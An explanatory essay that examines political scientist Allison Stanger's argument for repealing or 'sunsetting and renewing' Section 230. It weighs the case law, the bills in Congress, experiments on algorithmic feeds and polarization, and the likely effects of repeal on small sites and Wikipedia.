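# Allison Stanger's case for repealing Section 230 in the age of AI

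## What does Section 230 do, and what does Stanger want done with it?

Allison Stanger, a political scientist at Middlebury College with affiliations at Harvard, wants the United States to repeal Section 230, the 1996 law under which online services are generally not liable for what their users post. She argues that this protection lets social media companies profit from spreading harmful material without answering for it in court. She also argues that reforming the law is no longer enough because of generative AI (models that produce new text, images, sound or video in response to a prompt).

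### What the statute covers

Congress passed Section 230 in 1996 as part of the Communications Decency Act, a title of the Telecommunications Act. Most of the debate concerns two of its provisions. Subsection (c)(1) contains the "twenty-six words" that commentators often credit with creating the internet. It bars courts from treating the "provider or user" of an online service as "the publisher or speaker" of material that somebody else supplied. Under the statute, such a service is an "interactive computer service", which can be a social network, a review site, a newspaper's comment section or an internet access company. The source of the material is an "information content provider", meaning anyone who creates or develops content, in whole or in part.

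If a customer posts a review falsely accusing a plumber of theft, the plumber can sue the customer for defamation, but generally not the review site. If an employee of the site wrote part of the accusation, however, the site is a content provider for that part and can be sued over it. Because the statute includes the words "or user," a person who forwards someone else's defamatory email has the same protection as Facebook.

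Subsection (c)(2) protects services and users from liability for restricting, in good faith, material they consider "obscene, lewd, lascivious, filthy, excessively violent, harassing, or otherwise objectionable", even if the First Amendment would stop the government from restricting it. Makers of filtering tools get similar protection. Courts have also often used (c)(1) to dismiss suits over deleted posts, reasoning that a publisher's job includes deciding what to withdraw. Subsection (c)(1) does not require good faith.

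Section 230 does not affect federal criminal law or intellectual property law, so federal prosecutors can charge a website and a copyright owner can sue one. It also does not block laws on the privacy of electronic communications or state laws consistent with it. In 2018 Congress added another exception, for certain sex-trafficking claims, and it has not amended the section since.

### Why Congress acted, and how far the courts went

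Defamation law holds a publisher, such as a newspaper, liable for a libel much as it does the writer, but holds a distributor, such as a bookshop, liable only if it knew or had reason to know what it was selling. In the 1990s, two New York cases tested which rule applied to online services. In *Cubby v. CompuServe* (1991), a federal judge treated CompuServe as a distributor of a gossip newsletter supplied by an outside firm. CompuServe had not reviewed the newsletter before it went up, and the plaintiffs could not show that the company knew of the statements at issue. In *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* (1995), a state judge treated Prodigy as the publisher of an anonymous user's message board posts accusing a brokerage firm of fraud, because Prodigy exercised editorial control through content guidelines, software that screened for offensive words, and board leaders who could delete posts.

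Together, the rulings gave services a reason not to moderate at all. Representatives Christopher Cox, a Republican, and Ron Wyden, a Democrat, wrote Section 230 largely to remove that disincentive. Volume was another concern. At a Senate hearing for the law's thirtieth anniversary, Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz recalled the fear that early internet companies would face "ruinous lawsuits" over other people's speech (Lima-Strong, 2026).

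The courts then read (c)(1) broadly. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), an unknown person had posted advertisements on AOL for T-shirts joking about the Oklahoma City bombing and listed Kenneth Zeran's telephone number. Zeran received death threats and complained to AOL, but more posts appeared. He argued that AOL should at least be liable as a distributor once he had told it about the posts. The Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled that distributors were a kind of publisher for this purpose. It also feared that making services liable once they were notified would lead them to delete anything that drew a complaint. The text of (c)(1) does not mention distributors, and Justice Clarence Thomas questioned this reading in 2020. Still, *Zeran* became the standard interpretation. Critics dislike the law in large part because, under this interpretation, a service can know about an unlawful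 post, leave it up and keep its immunity.

Unlike these cases, *Force v. Facebook* (2019) involved a recommender system, the software that chooses and ranks what each user sees. Victims of Hamas attacks in Israel and their relatives alleged that Facebook's algorithms had directed Hamas material to receptive users. A majority of the Second Circuit held that arranging other people's content and matching it to readers is what publishers do, so (c)(1) barred the claims. Chief Judge Robert Katzmann dissented in part because he considered a suggestion to befriend someone or join a group to be Facebook's own message.

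The Supreme Court took up the question in *Gonzalez v. Google*, brought by the family of an American student whom Islamic State gunmen had killed in Paris in 2015. The family complained that YouTube had recommended the group's videos. In 2023 the justices declined to interpret Section 230 because they thought the complaint failed anyway under a companion ruling on aiding terrorism. *Policy 101*, a primer by Stanger, Nazir and Hubbard from Harvard's Ash Center, pairs *Force* and *Gonzalez* as landmark cases in which platforms avoided liability for promoting terrorist content. That is right about the outcomes, but only *Force* was decided on Section 230. Lower courts have since divided over the question *Gonzalez* left open.

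Section 230's protection also weakened procedurally in August 2026, when the Ninth Circuit, whose territory includes Silicon Valley, ruled that the law is a defense against liability and not an immunity from being sued. Masnick and Beadon, in *Section 230 stories* on the blog Techdirt, treat the ruling as a serious loss because, in their view, the law's main practical value was getting baseless cases thrown out as early as possible.

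### From repeal to "repeal and renew"

Stanger joined the debate in February 2024 with an essay in *Wired*, "The One Internet Hack That Could Save Everything", written with Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist and virtual reality pioneer. Two months later she made her case to the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Stanger (2024), in *Prepared Testimony and Statement for the Record*, credits the essay for several of her main points. One is that people online can no longer simply speak to one another, because an algorithm determines how widely each person is heard and speakers have to tailor what they say to it. Another is that the companies have become "more than carriers, and yet not publishers". She also argues that AI developers need society to communicate better, because a model is only as good as the data behind it.

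Stanger told the committee that reform might have been enough before generative AI, but that AI "will automate all these damages". She thought Congress should have given the law a sunset from the start, so that it would expire on a set date unless renewed. Her statement that Section 230 gives recommender systems a "blanket exemption" went further than the case law, because the Supreme Court had left that question undecided the year before. Even then, she wanted repeal to come with some way to prevent "gotcha" litigation and a standard of reasonable efforts instead of perfection, which would require someone to write new rules.

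Stanger (2024) made the fullest version of the repeal argument that summer in *The First Amendment Meets the Virtual Public Square*, published in the journal *Daedalus*. She disagreed with a commission that the legal scholars Lee Bollinger and Geoffrey Stone had convened two years earlier. The commission had concluded that abolishing Section 230 would do more harm than good, because it would favor the largest platforms. It proposed to make the law's protection conditional on joining a self-regulatory body under a new federal agency. Stanger called this reasonable for its time. But the commission had reported just before ChatGPT appeared, and she thought no agency could oversee the volume of automated disinformation to come. She wanted Congress to repeal the law and the country to also build a new public internet, where citizens would own their data and advertising would no longer pay for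 everything.

Later in 2024 her position shifted. In *Sunset and Renew*, Lanier, Stanger and Audrey Tang (Taiwan's first digital minister) still welcomed a House proposal to let the law expire, but they called mere repeal "insufficient". They proposed to "repeal and renew" by ending Section 230 and passing a new law that protects citizens' direct speech but not algorithmic amplification, the extra reach that a recommender system gives to a piece of content.

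The argument shifted on Wikipedia. In her April testimony, Stanger was "not convinced" that repeal endangered the site, because humans edit it and its articles are not made to go viral. In *Sunset and Renew*, Lanier and colleagues called the writer Cory Doctorow's worries about Wikipedia and small providers "valid" and relied on "carefully crafted legislation" to meet them. This brings Stanger much closer to the reformers, since a rule that protects hosting but not amplification could just as well be an amendment to Section 230. She still differs mainly in wanting the old law to end first, so that Congress has to write the new one.

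Stanger and colleagues make the same plan the first recommendation of their Ash Center primer. They also recommend rules that would let users carry their data and social connections from one service to another, and public investment in digital infrastructure. Since then Stanger has framed the problem in more constitutional terms. The abstract of her December 2025 Harvard lecture, the Weatherhead Center's *Who Elected Big Tech?* (2025), describes technology companies as "digital sovereigns" that hold something like governmental power over speech without a government's constitutional duties. It traces their position to Section 230 but proposes no specific legislative remedy. Her 2024 testimony dated the book of the same name to 2025, but a bookseller now lists Stanger's *Who Elected Big Tech?* (2027) for about June 8, 2027, with a description that calls for "more than regulatory tweaking".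 For now, "repeal and renew" is her most developed statement of what Congress should do.

### Twenty-six words or the whole section

At the House hearing, Stanger called repeal simple, since "all it takes is deleting twenty-six words". Those words are subsection (c)(1), so deleting them would leave in place (c)(2), the protection for removing objectionable material. The main bill now before the Senate, however, would repeal the entire section.

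The difference matters most when a user sues over a deleted post. If (c)(2) survives, the company can still argue that it acted in good faith. If the whole section is repealed, the company has to rely on its terms of service and its First Amendment right to choose what it carries. Stanger does not make clear in her writing which repeal she wants, though one of her arguments seems to work only if the whole section is repealed. Some critics fear that companies without immunity would censor too much. Stanger replied in *Daedalus* that users could sue for breach of contract if the censorship were politically motivated. If (c)(2) were still in force, those users would probably have to overcome the good-faith defense first.

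Deleting (c)(1) alone could bring back the *Prodigy* problem. Subsection (c)(2) protects a service from liability for what it removes, but it is much less clear whether it would also stop a court from treating a service that moderates as the publisher of everything it leaves up. A replacement law could resolve this, but *Sunset and Renew* does not mention (c)(2).

### The bills in Congress

In 2024, Stanger endorsed a proposal from the Energy and Commerce Committee's Republican chair, Cathy McMorris Rodgers, and its senior Democrat, Frank Pallone. It would have ended Section 230 on December 31, 2025, but Congress never enacted it. The *Daedalus* essay describes the proposal as a bill introduced in the House, though the committee announcement cited in its endnotes calls it "draft legislation".

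Two successors followed in December 2025. The U.S. Senate's *Sunset Section 230 Act* (2025), S. 3546, would repeal the whole section two years after enactment. Republican Lindsey Graham and Democrat Dick Durbin led its ten sponsors, five from each party. The sponsors may not all want to abolish the immunity. In *Durbin, Graham Introduce Bill To Sunset Section 230 Immunity For Tech Companies* (2025), published by Durbin's office, Senator Richard Blumenthal presented the bill as an ultimatum to the industry: "negotiate sensible reforms now or lose your absolute immunity forever".

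The House bill, Republican Harriet Hageman's H.R. 6746, has one substantive sentence, under which Section 230 would have no force after December 31, 2026 (U.S. House of Representatives, *Sunset To Reform Section 230 Act*, 2025). Hageman also wants a deadline to force a rewrite, but her complaint is nearly the reverse of Stanger's. She objects to the freedom that (c)(2) gives companies to remove "otherwise objectionable" posts, and would let them remove only unlawful ones (Congresswoman Harriet Hageman's office, *Congresswoman Hageman Introduces the Sunset to Reform Section 230 Act*, 2025). Supporters of expiry would therefore want quite different laws afterwards. Another House bill, Jimmy Patronis's PROTECT Act, would also repeal the section.

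None of this has come close to passing. According to Roll Call's *Online liability shield still a lightning rod after 30 years* (2026), the Commerce Committee had not held a markup of S. 3546, where it would amend the bill and vote on it, by the March 2026 hearing. Cruz, who had once called for total repeal, now opposed it because he expected it to make platforms censor more to protect themselves. Lima-Strong reported that senators of both parties largely rejected repeal or a sunset. The bill-tracking page *Sunset To Reform Section 230 Act*, from the trade group Free Speech Coalition, lists no action on the House bill, H.R. 6746, after its introduction.

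The session after the November 2026 elections has not changed this. *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation* (Mollenkamp, 2026) describes an effort to attach online safety measures to the annual defense bill. The measure already in the Senate's text is narrower and would let more victims of child sexual exploitation sue platforms that intentionally, knowingly or recklessly facilitated the abuse.

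The new Congress convenes on January 3, 2027, with Democrats in control of both chambers, as Hendrix and Jackson (2026) note in *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*. Bills not enacted by the end of the old Congress lapse, and a member who wants to revive one must reintroduce it and start over in committee. S. 3546 would also need new leaders, because Graham died in 2026, according to a U.S. Senate resolution, and Durbin retires in January, according to Mollenkamp. Cruz will lose the Commerce Committee chair, which removes one obstacle to a vote, but senators from both parties voiced doubts in March.

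## Does Section 230 cause the harms of algorithmic amplification?

Stanger's case for repeal depends on a causal chain from Section 230's liability rule to angry voters and unhappy teenagers. Researchers have found fairly good evidence that recommender systems favor anger and partisanship, at least on Twitter. The evidence is weaker that the law led to the advertising business, or that ranking causes lasting harm.

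### How the argument runs

Stanger argues that companies such as Google, Twitter and Facebook, protected by Section 230, grew by giving their services away. She told the House committee that users and their personal data became the product and advertising provided the revenue. Advertisers want attention, so the companies built recommender systems to increase engagement, which she equates with time spent on the platform. In her account, people are "most engaged by that which enrages them", so angry posts spread furthest, and the quarrels they start continue offline and lead to more extremism online. She says this harms teenagers' mental health, pushes the political middle out of public debate, and lets foreign governments manipulate elections.

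Stanger calls the algorithm's control over each speaker's reach "the allocation of virality". She compares it to a constitution that required citizens to speak through actors or lawyers answering to the Dutch East India Company. She also thinks scale changes the nature of some speech, since one person yelling a threat in passing is very different from a million people doing it. She would model a remedy on the law on Ponzi schemes, which limits one kind of runaway transaction and leaves ordinary finance alone.

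Techdirt founder Mike Masnick called this ahistorical in the site's *Congressional Testimony On Section 230 Was So Wrong*. Before the internet, he argues, most people could reach only friends, colleagues and neighbors unless a publisher or broadcaster let them through, and software now ranks posts because there are too many to read. He is right on both points. Even a chronological feed gives more reach to whoever posts most often. But the old gatekeepers were generally liable for what they let through, and Stanger objects that platforms now choose an audience for each item without taking that responsibility. Her phrase describes a real power, but she still has to show that companies use it harmfully and that Section 230 is the reason.

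### What her case studies show

Much of Stanger's evidence comes from *Social Media & the January 6th Attack on the U.S. Capitol* (2023), an unpublished draft by staff of the House committee that investigated the attack. The committee's "Purple team" produced it, according to Tech Policy Press' *Read the January 6 Committee Social Media Report*. Committee leaders kept most of its detail out of their final report. Stanger suggests that public indifference may be one reason. NCJA's *Social Media Firms Failed to Halt Online Extremism, House Staff Said*, a summary of Washington Post reporting, says the leaders were reluctant to examine extremism in the Republican Party beyond Donald Trump and worried about a public battle with powerful companies.

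Stanger cites the draft's figure of more than 1,700 Facebook groups that contained at least one January 6 defendant. This suggests that Facebook groups were a common meeting place for the people who attacked the Capitol. It does not show how they came to join the groups, and one very active defendant could account for dozens of them.

According to the draft, the first "Stop the Steal" group gained 361,292 members in less than a day before Facebook removed it. Staff counted 321 such groups between election day and the end of November 2020, and Facebook acted against only 43. Organizers did much of the recruiting by hand. 0.3% of members sent 30% of the invitations, and some used several accounts to get around limits. In October, Facebook had stopped recommending political groups and any group less than 21 days old, and it never lifted those two restrictions. Its group recommendations therefore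 probably did little for the movement, although the news feed could again boost posts from such groups after December 7.

The committee's staff called the role of recommendation algorithms in January 6 "not insignificant" but judged that poor moderation and inconsistent policies contributed more, which is awkward for Stanger's argument. They also blamed Facebook's inaction more on fear of angering Republican politicians than on the pursuit of engagement. Stanger quotes the draft on that fear, yet concludes that Facebook's moderation is "hostage to its bottom line". Her best evidence is a request from the company's growth team, weeks after the attack, to lift the emergency limits on groups. An internal assessment had found that lower invitation limits cut confirmed invitations by 16% to 29% and new memberships by 3% to 5%. The request had a clear commercial motive, but the motive in most of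 the draft's other Facebook examples is political.

Two stories in *Social Media & the January 6th Attack on the U.S. Capitol* support the "allocation of virality" better than anything Stanger takes from it. In 2018 Facebook staff reported that political parties across Europe had complained about a change in the ranking algorithm. Angry posts about opponents did better after the change, so the parties wrote more of them, while privately asking whether Facebook could return their pages to the old system. Eric Barber, a West Virginia state lawmaker who took part in the attack, told committee staff that his radicalization began when he noticed that angry posts got his campaign more engagement. In both cases speakers changed what they said to suit the algorithm, much as Stanger describes.

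Evidence from Europe is also a problem for Stanger's argument, because Section 230 is an American statute. European Union law gives platforms more limited protection, as she notes, yet Facebook's ranking still rewarded anger there. This is not decisive, since a company may design one product around the law of its home country, but it does suggest that moderate liability is not enough to change how a feed works.

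Anika Collier Navaroli's account of Twitter is mainly about weak enforcement. She was the most senior member of Twitter's US safety policy team on January 6. Her team had written a policy on coded incitement after Trump told the Proud Boys, a far-right group, to "stand back and stand by", but Twitter's leadership never authorized the team to delete tweets under it. After rioters stormed the Capitol, her superiors told her to find a reason to suspend Trump. She testified that any other user would have lost their account long before. Twitter executives replied that she had ignored the company's significant steps against hateful content.

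Navaroli also said that Twitter amplified Trump's rhetoric, but the decisions she described in detail were about what to leave up. Section 230 made it legally safer to leave tweets up, but that probably didn't decide the matter. The First Amendment protects much violent political rhetoric that falls short of incitement, so few people could have sued over it anyway. The committee's staff thought Twitter held back from removing tweets out of political fear and pride in being the president's favorite platform.

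Stanger's other major case is the Christchurch massacre of March 2019, when a gunman used a head-mounted camera to livestream his attack on two mosques in New Zealand. Users uploaded copies faster than Facebook and other companies could remove them, and the footage drew millions of views. This mostly shows how quickly people can spread a video by themselves and how poorly real-time moderation works. The companies already wanted the footage gone, so a lack of legal pressure does not explain their failure to contain it that day. Liability might have made Facebook more cautious about offering livestreaming to everyone, but Stanger does not make that argument.

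### Did the law create the business model?

Lanier and Stanger wrote in *Wired* that Section 230 "forced a certain sort of business plan into prominence", namely advertising. In Techdirt's *Has Wired Given Up On Fact Checking?*, Masnick replied that the history contradicts this. CompuServe and Prodigy, whose lawsuits led Congress to write the law, charged subscriptions. AOL did too, and it was earning more from subscribers than from advertisers when it won the first big Section 230 case. Advertising had paid for media for centuries before the law passed in 1996. Techdirt itself relies on Section 230 for its comment section and is funded by reader support.

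Masnick makes a similar argument about recommender systems. He says the first company to really focus on algorithmic recommendations was Netflix, which suggested films and hosted no user posts.

CompuServe and Prodigy sold subscriptions before Section 230 existed, so they cannot show what companies do once they have immunity. A supporter of Stanger could point out that online services charged money before the law and became free afterwards, although falling costs and the spread of the web are more likely explanations. AOL and Techdirt are stronger counterexamples because both had immunity and did not depend on advertising. Netflix shows that people want recommendations whatever the liability rule. But Netflix chose the films it carried, so it is weak evidence of how a company would rank millions of unchecked posts if it could be sued over them.

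Masnick is right about copyright. According to the essay, Section 230 makes people whose work has been copied bear the burden of sending takedown notices. But those notices come from a different statute, the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, and Section 230 doesn't affect copyright law. Repealing it therefore wouldn't help the local news businesses whose decline the essay mentions in the same passage, at least to the extent that copying is the cause.

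Stanger can drop the claim that Section 230 created the advertising model and still keep much of her argument. Suppose another thousand views of a post earn a company *r* in advertising and add *c* in expected legal costs. A company that cares only about profit will keep spreading the post as long as *r* is greater than *c*. For user posts, Section 230 pushes *c* close to zero, and *Force v. Facebook* extended that protection to recommendations. The company spreads the post to earn advertising money, and the immunity removes a cost that might have stopped it. *Interpreting the Ambiguities of Section 230*, an article in the Yale Journal on Regulation, makes roughly this weaker claim when it says the law "enabled the business models" of the technology giants. Stanger sometimes comes close to it too, as when she calls Section 230, in *Daedalus*, the "foundation" of the advertising model.

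This version is much more plausible, but it covers less. Without Section 230, *c* would rise only for posts that give somebody a legal claim, such as defamation or a true threat. It would stay near zero for most partisan abuse and, as Techdirt points out, for nearly all harassment outside the most extreme cases, because the First Amendment protects such speech. Repeal could still slow lawful posts indirectly, because a company that cannot cheaply tell defamation from ordinary anger might limit the spread of both. Stanger would welcome that, since she wants to "slow things down" in general. But nobody could sue over most of the content that worries her most.

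### What the feed experiments measured

Masnick also disputes the link between engagement and anger. He says that a company that optimizes only for engagement ends up driving away users and advertisers, and that Facebook and YouTube have spent years toning down their algorithms for that reason. Some evidence in the January 6 draft supports him. YouTube said in 2021 that demoting "salacious or tabloid-type content" had raised watch time by 0.5%. But that is the company's own figure for one kind of content, and independent researchers found something different on Twitter.

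For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) recruited 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm chose for each person, and the researchers compared them with the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then rated the tweets in random order. This design separates the algorithm's effect from people's choices about whom to follow, which many earlier studies could not do.

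The tweets the algorithm selected expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much ratings typically vary). They were also more partisan and more hostile to the other political side, each by 0.24. Among political tweets alone, the difference in anger was 0.75, which is large for this kind of research. Readers felt worse about their political opponents afterward, by 0.17.

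Milli and colleagues also asked participants whether they wanted to see tweets like these. Participants slightly preferred the algorithm's selection overall, but they liked its political tweets less than those in the chronological feed. This counts against the defense that angry political feeds give people what they want. Ranking tweets by stated preference was not an easy fix, though. The researchers' simulation of such a feed was less hostile mainly because it dropped tweets from the other side and attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on opponents stayed about as common.

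The audit is good evidence that engagement-based ranking favored anger on Twitter in early 2023. But it covered only that period, and its participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users generally. It also measured reactions to single tweets, and those reactions may fade within minutes.

Longer experiments on attitudes have given mixed results. The best-known null result comes from a study with Meta during the 2020 election. Andrew Guess and colleagues (2023) replaced the algorithmic feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones. Milli and colleagues report that the change had no significant effect on affective polarization (dislike of the other party and its supporters), measured between two weeks and three months later. If Facebook's ranking had increased users' dislike of their opponents, turning it off for up to three months did not noticeably reverse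 that increase.

An experiment on X (formerly Twitter) did change how people felt. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, used a language model to reorder the feeds of 1,256 consenting users for ten days. Seeing more posts that expressed partisan animosity or antidemocratic attitudes worsened participants' feelings toward the other party by about two points on a 100-point scale, and seeing fewer improved them by about the same amount. Seeing more of these posts also immediately increased anger and sadness. The two-point shift is small, though the experiment was short. It tested only a particular kind of post and did not compare X's ordinary algorithm with a feed without one.

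A larger experiment by Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) made that comparison by randomly assigning nearly 5,000 active American users of X to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Engagement rose among people who switched to the algorithmic feed, and their opinions moved to the right. According to a blog post that quotes *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, these users were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues that Republicans consider important, and 5.5 points more likely to call the investigations into Trump unacceptable. Nature Asia reports that the algorithm showed more conservative and activist posts and demoted traditional news outlets.

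Turning the algorithm off had little effect. People had started following conservative activists while it was on, and those accounts kept appearing in their feeds afterwards. This may help explain the earlier null result, because everyone in the Meta study had already used an algorithmic feed. The two studies also covered different platforms and years, so they do not necessarily conflict.

The X experiment supports Stanger's belief that whoever controls a feed has political power. It gives less support to her account of rage and division because, according to a research summary of *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, the algorithm did not measurably change partisanship or affective polarization. A move toward conservative opinions is also not a harm in itself, and no court would award damages for one.

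All of these experiments may miss the effect that matters most to Stanger. They change some people's feeds while everyone else keeps posting as before. If politicians and activists have already learned to write angrier posts, a chronological feed will be full of those posts too. Milli and colleagues raise this possibility about their own audit and the Meta study, and the complaints from European parties suggest it is real. But nobody has measured the size of this effect, so we can't tell from the existing evidence how much angrier ranking has made a country's politics.

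### The evidence on teenagers

The evidence is even thinner for teenagers. Stanger told Congress that the Facebook Files, a set of leaked internal documents, show that Meta knew its engagement algorithms were harming the mental health of teenage girls and did "nothing notable" about it. Masnick reads the same documents as evidence that Meta was looking for harm so that it could reduce it. By Techdirt's count, Meta found no significant harm in 23 of the 24 categories it examined.

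Neither description settles much. A count of categories does not show how many girls were affected in the remaining category, or how badly. Stanger attributes the harm to engagement algorithms in particular, but a girl who feels worse after using Instagram may be reacting to her friends' photographs, cruel messages or the hours she has lost. Ranking could contribute to all of these, and researchers would have to vary the ranking to measure how much.

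Her other sources have the same gap. She cites the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, who argues that solo screen time has displaced children's play, a problem that would exist even with a chronological feed. In *Daedalus*, Stanger writes that the US surgeon general warned in 2023 of a "causal connection" between social media and young people's mental health problems, but the New York Times headline in her endnote says only that social media "may harm" them.

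The feed experiments do not fill this gap. The Twitter audit included only adults. Both it and the reranking experiment on X measured passing emotions such as anger and sadness, which are very different from depression or an eating disorder. Stanger's claim about teenage girls could well be true, but her evidence does not isolate amplification as the cause.

The connection to Section 230 is more direct here than in her other cases, because Meta's lawyers have invoked the law against lawsuits over harm to young users. Courts remain divided over whether the immunity covers algorithmic recommendations, so Masnick goes too far when he responds in Techdirt that it covers only user content and has nothing to do with harm from an algorithm. Section 230 does not block every such claim, since some of these lawsuits reached verdicts in 2026 while the law was still in force.

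## What would happen if Section 230 were repealed?

Repeal would mostly help people with a legal claim over a particular post, such as a libel that a site knows about and refuses to take down. It would also expose small sites to lawsuits they could win but not afford to fight. It would do less about the angry posts that worry Stanger, because most of them are lawful and courts already let some lawsuits over recommender systems and addictive design proceed.

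### Stanger's forecast

Stanger told the House committee that repeal would bring "an explosion of lawsuits" and more cautious moderation. She thinks the courts would then work out how the First Amendment applies online, starting from the kinds of speech it protects less, such as defamation and incitement. Companies would "need only uphold the First Amendment", and judges would develop tests to help them do it. She expects less virality, a shift toward decentralized networks that no single company controls, and new demand for local media. She also thinks courts would allow stricter policing of content from abroad.

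Stanger doubts that repeal would cost the industry much. Her evidence is X, which under Elon Musk has supported the kinds of posts that might create liability without Section 230. One investor estimated that X had lost more than 70% of its value, and Stanger suggests that repeal might help it recover some of that value. But X had immunity throughout, so the example could equally show that bad moderation lowers a platform's value even without legal liability.

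Stanger's safeguards would help defendants most at the end of a case. Under her "reasonable efforts" standard, a site with a sensible system for handling complaints would not be liable for every post it missed. But whether efforts were reasonable usually depends on the facts, and judges tend to leave such questions until both sides have exchanged evidence. A small defendant may run out of money before then. Her other proposals, a way to avoid "gotcha" suits and an "orderly way to adjudicate controversial cases", could help if they created a quick, cheap tribunal, but she does not describe one.

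### Would courts write the new rules?

In Techdirt's reply to the *Wired* essay, Masnick objects that companies cannot "uphold the First Amendment", because it restricts only the government. Stanger agrees in *Daedalus*, where she calls the amendment "mute on corporate suppression of free expression". Repeal would therefore not give anyone a constitutional right to stay on Facebook. If companies did choose to carry everything the First Amendment protects, they would have to keep most harassment, and a knitting forum could not ban politics, as Masnick points out.

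Her forecast makes more sense as a claim about lawsuits. Courts are part of the government, so before ordering a site to pay damages, judges would have to decide how far the Constitution protects it. The Supreme Court did this for bookshops in *Smith v. California* (1959), when it struck down an ordinance that punished booksellers for stocking obscene books even if they did not know what was in them.

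Some evidence also suggests that ordinary law could have adapted without Congress. In *Lunney v. Prodigy* (1999), an impostor opened accounts in a teenager's name and sent vulgar and threatening messages. New York's highest court ruled for Prodigy under defamation law, without relying on Section 230.

Daphne Keller, a legal scholar at Stanford and former Google lawyer, expects repeal to be much less orderly. In her Senate testimony, *Statement of Daphne Keller* (2026), she argues that every state has its own grounds for suing and every platform presents different facts, so plaintiffs could always say that the last ruling did not apply to them. Judges would probably settle the basic questions eventually, but that could take years, and the first defendants would pay the legal costs.

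### The moderator's dilemma

If courts went back to distributor liability, a site's liability would depend on what it knew or had reason to know. A site that never read its users' posts would know about very few of them, so it would have a legal reason not to look. Once somebody complained about a post, however, the site would know about it, and could either delete it at almost no expense or keep it and risk a lawsuit. A single post earns so little that the site would usually delete it, even if the complaint was probably false.

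Masnick predicts that sites would either moderate as little as possible or remove posts very aggressively. The same site could do both, by ignoring posts until someone complains and then deleting whatever they complained about.

Copyright law, which Section 230 has never covered, suggests what sites could face after a repeal. The video site Vimeo employed moderators to remove obscenity and hate speech. According to Keller, it then spent well over a decade in court over whether those moderators had also seen pirated material and left it up. Sites could also receive many invalid complaints. Europe's "right to be forgotten" lets people ask search engines to remove results about them, and Google says that nearly half of the claims against 7.8 million webpages were legally invalid. A small forum without Google's staff might comply with such claims without checking them.

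Large platforms would probably keep moderating, since advertisers dislike appearing next to abuse. They would be more likely to remove too much, especially accusations against people who can afford lawyers. A platform has no practical way to check whether a report of local corruption is true.

If Congress repealed only (c)(1), a site could still remove abuse with little legal risk from the person who posted it. But it would have even more reason to remove disputed posts, since keeping them could expose it to liability and removing them would carry almost no legal risk. Ordinary users who share other people's posts would also lose their protection.

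### Small sites and Wikipedia

A lawsuit can bankrupt a company that has done nothing illegal. Copyright owners sued YouTube and Veoh, a small competitor, on very similar claims, and both companies won on nearly identical grounds. Keller told the Senate that YouTube spent more than $100 million on legal fees and remained dominant, but Veoh went bankrupt in the process.

Section 230 often lets a judge dismiss a case before most legal costs arise. Keller says that an early-stage startup has about $55,000 a month for all its expenses, while Masnick estimates that a full First Amendment defense costs hundreds of thousands of dollars. Even at $200,000, one lawsuit would use up nearly four months of the startup's budget. Some of these suits would fail even without Section 230, though winning on other grounds may take longer and cost more. In a study that Keller cites of cases where platforms invoked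 Section 230, courts relied mainly on that law in 42% and rejected the claims on other grounds in 28%.

Stanger told the House hearing that small businesses are better able than giant companies to oversee what is on their platforms. In *Daedalus* she added that generative AI could do much of their moderation, and she asked whether frivolous lawsuits would be worse than letting companies "knowingly endanger the lives of teenagers".

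AI probably makes moderation cheaper, and it can spot threats and slurs. But it can't determine whether a restaurant really poisoned a customer, and the site would still have to pay for a lawyer if the restaurant sued. Software that reads every post might also give a site the "reason to know" that makes a distributor liable. Congress could exempt services below a certain size, which would let it address the harm to teenagers without putting this burden on small sites.

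Wikipedia's editors have First Amendment rights and its articles rarely go viral, but these facts, which at first reassured Stanger, would not help much in court. People lose defamation cases despite their First Amendment rights, and a false accusation in a Wikipedia article can ruin its subject's reputation without going viral. Volunteers write the articles, so a plaintiff looking for money would sue the Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that hosts the site.

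Decentralized networks would face the same problem. Stanger calls Bluesky and Mastodon "decentralized autonomous organizations", or DAOs. A DAO is a way of running an organization, often through votes tied to cryptocurrency tokens, and Masnick writes in Techdirt that he knows of no social network that works this way. Her forecast does not depend on the term. Its more serious weakness is that volunteers run many Mastodon servers, and without (c)(1) each server could be liable for what its users post. Mastodon limits virality by design, as Stanger would like, but Masnick notes that Bluesky does not, so decentralization alone would not slow the spread of posts.

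### The 2018 test

FOSTA, the 2018 law that created Section 230's sex-trafficking exception, is the nearest thing to a test of repeal. It opened websites to certain civil suits and state prosecutions. It also created a federal crime of running a website with the intent to promote or facilitate prostitution.

Craigslist closed its American personal ads within days of Congress passing FOSTA, the 2018 bill that limited Section 230 immunity in sex-trafficking cases, and before the president signed it. It said it could not take the risk without jeopardizing its other services. This is the over-removal that critics of repeal predict, since most people who used those ads had nothing to do with trafficking.

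There was less sign of the accountability that supporters wanted. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, reported in June 2021 that prosecutors had used FOSTA's new crime only once and had succeeded with older charges such as racketeering and money laundering. One person had sought damages under the new provision, and a court had dismissed the claim. The office also found that sites had moved abroad, which made evidence harder to collect. FOSTA was not the only cause, because the FBI had seized Backpage, the leading site for such advertising, a few days before the law took effect.

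FOSTA is an imperfect guide to full repeal. Site operators who fear prison will be more cautious than those who fear a defamation suit, and the audit's count left out victims' lawsuits under older trafficking law. Still, FOSTA suggests that companies react to a new legal risk long before a court explains how large it is. The wave of court rulings Stanger describes might therefore come after many sites had closed their riskier sections.

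### Could "repeal and renew" work?

Stanger's later plan is meant to avoid much of this damage by keeping protection for hosting. Lanier and colleagues would separate "service providers" from "engagement-optimizing platforms" and hold the platforms accountable for "demonstrable harm" caused by their algorithms. Wikipedia and public libraries would stay protected. They call the distinction "readily definable" because companies openly advertise and sell algorithmic curation for engagement.

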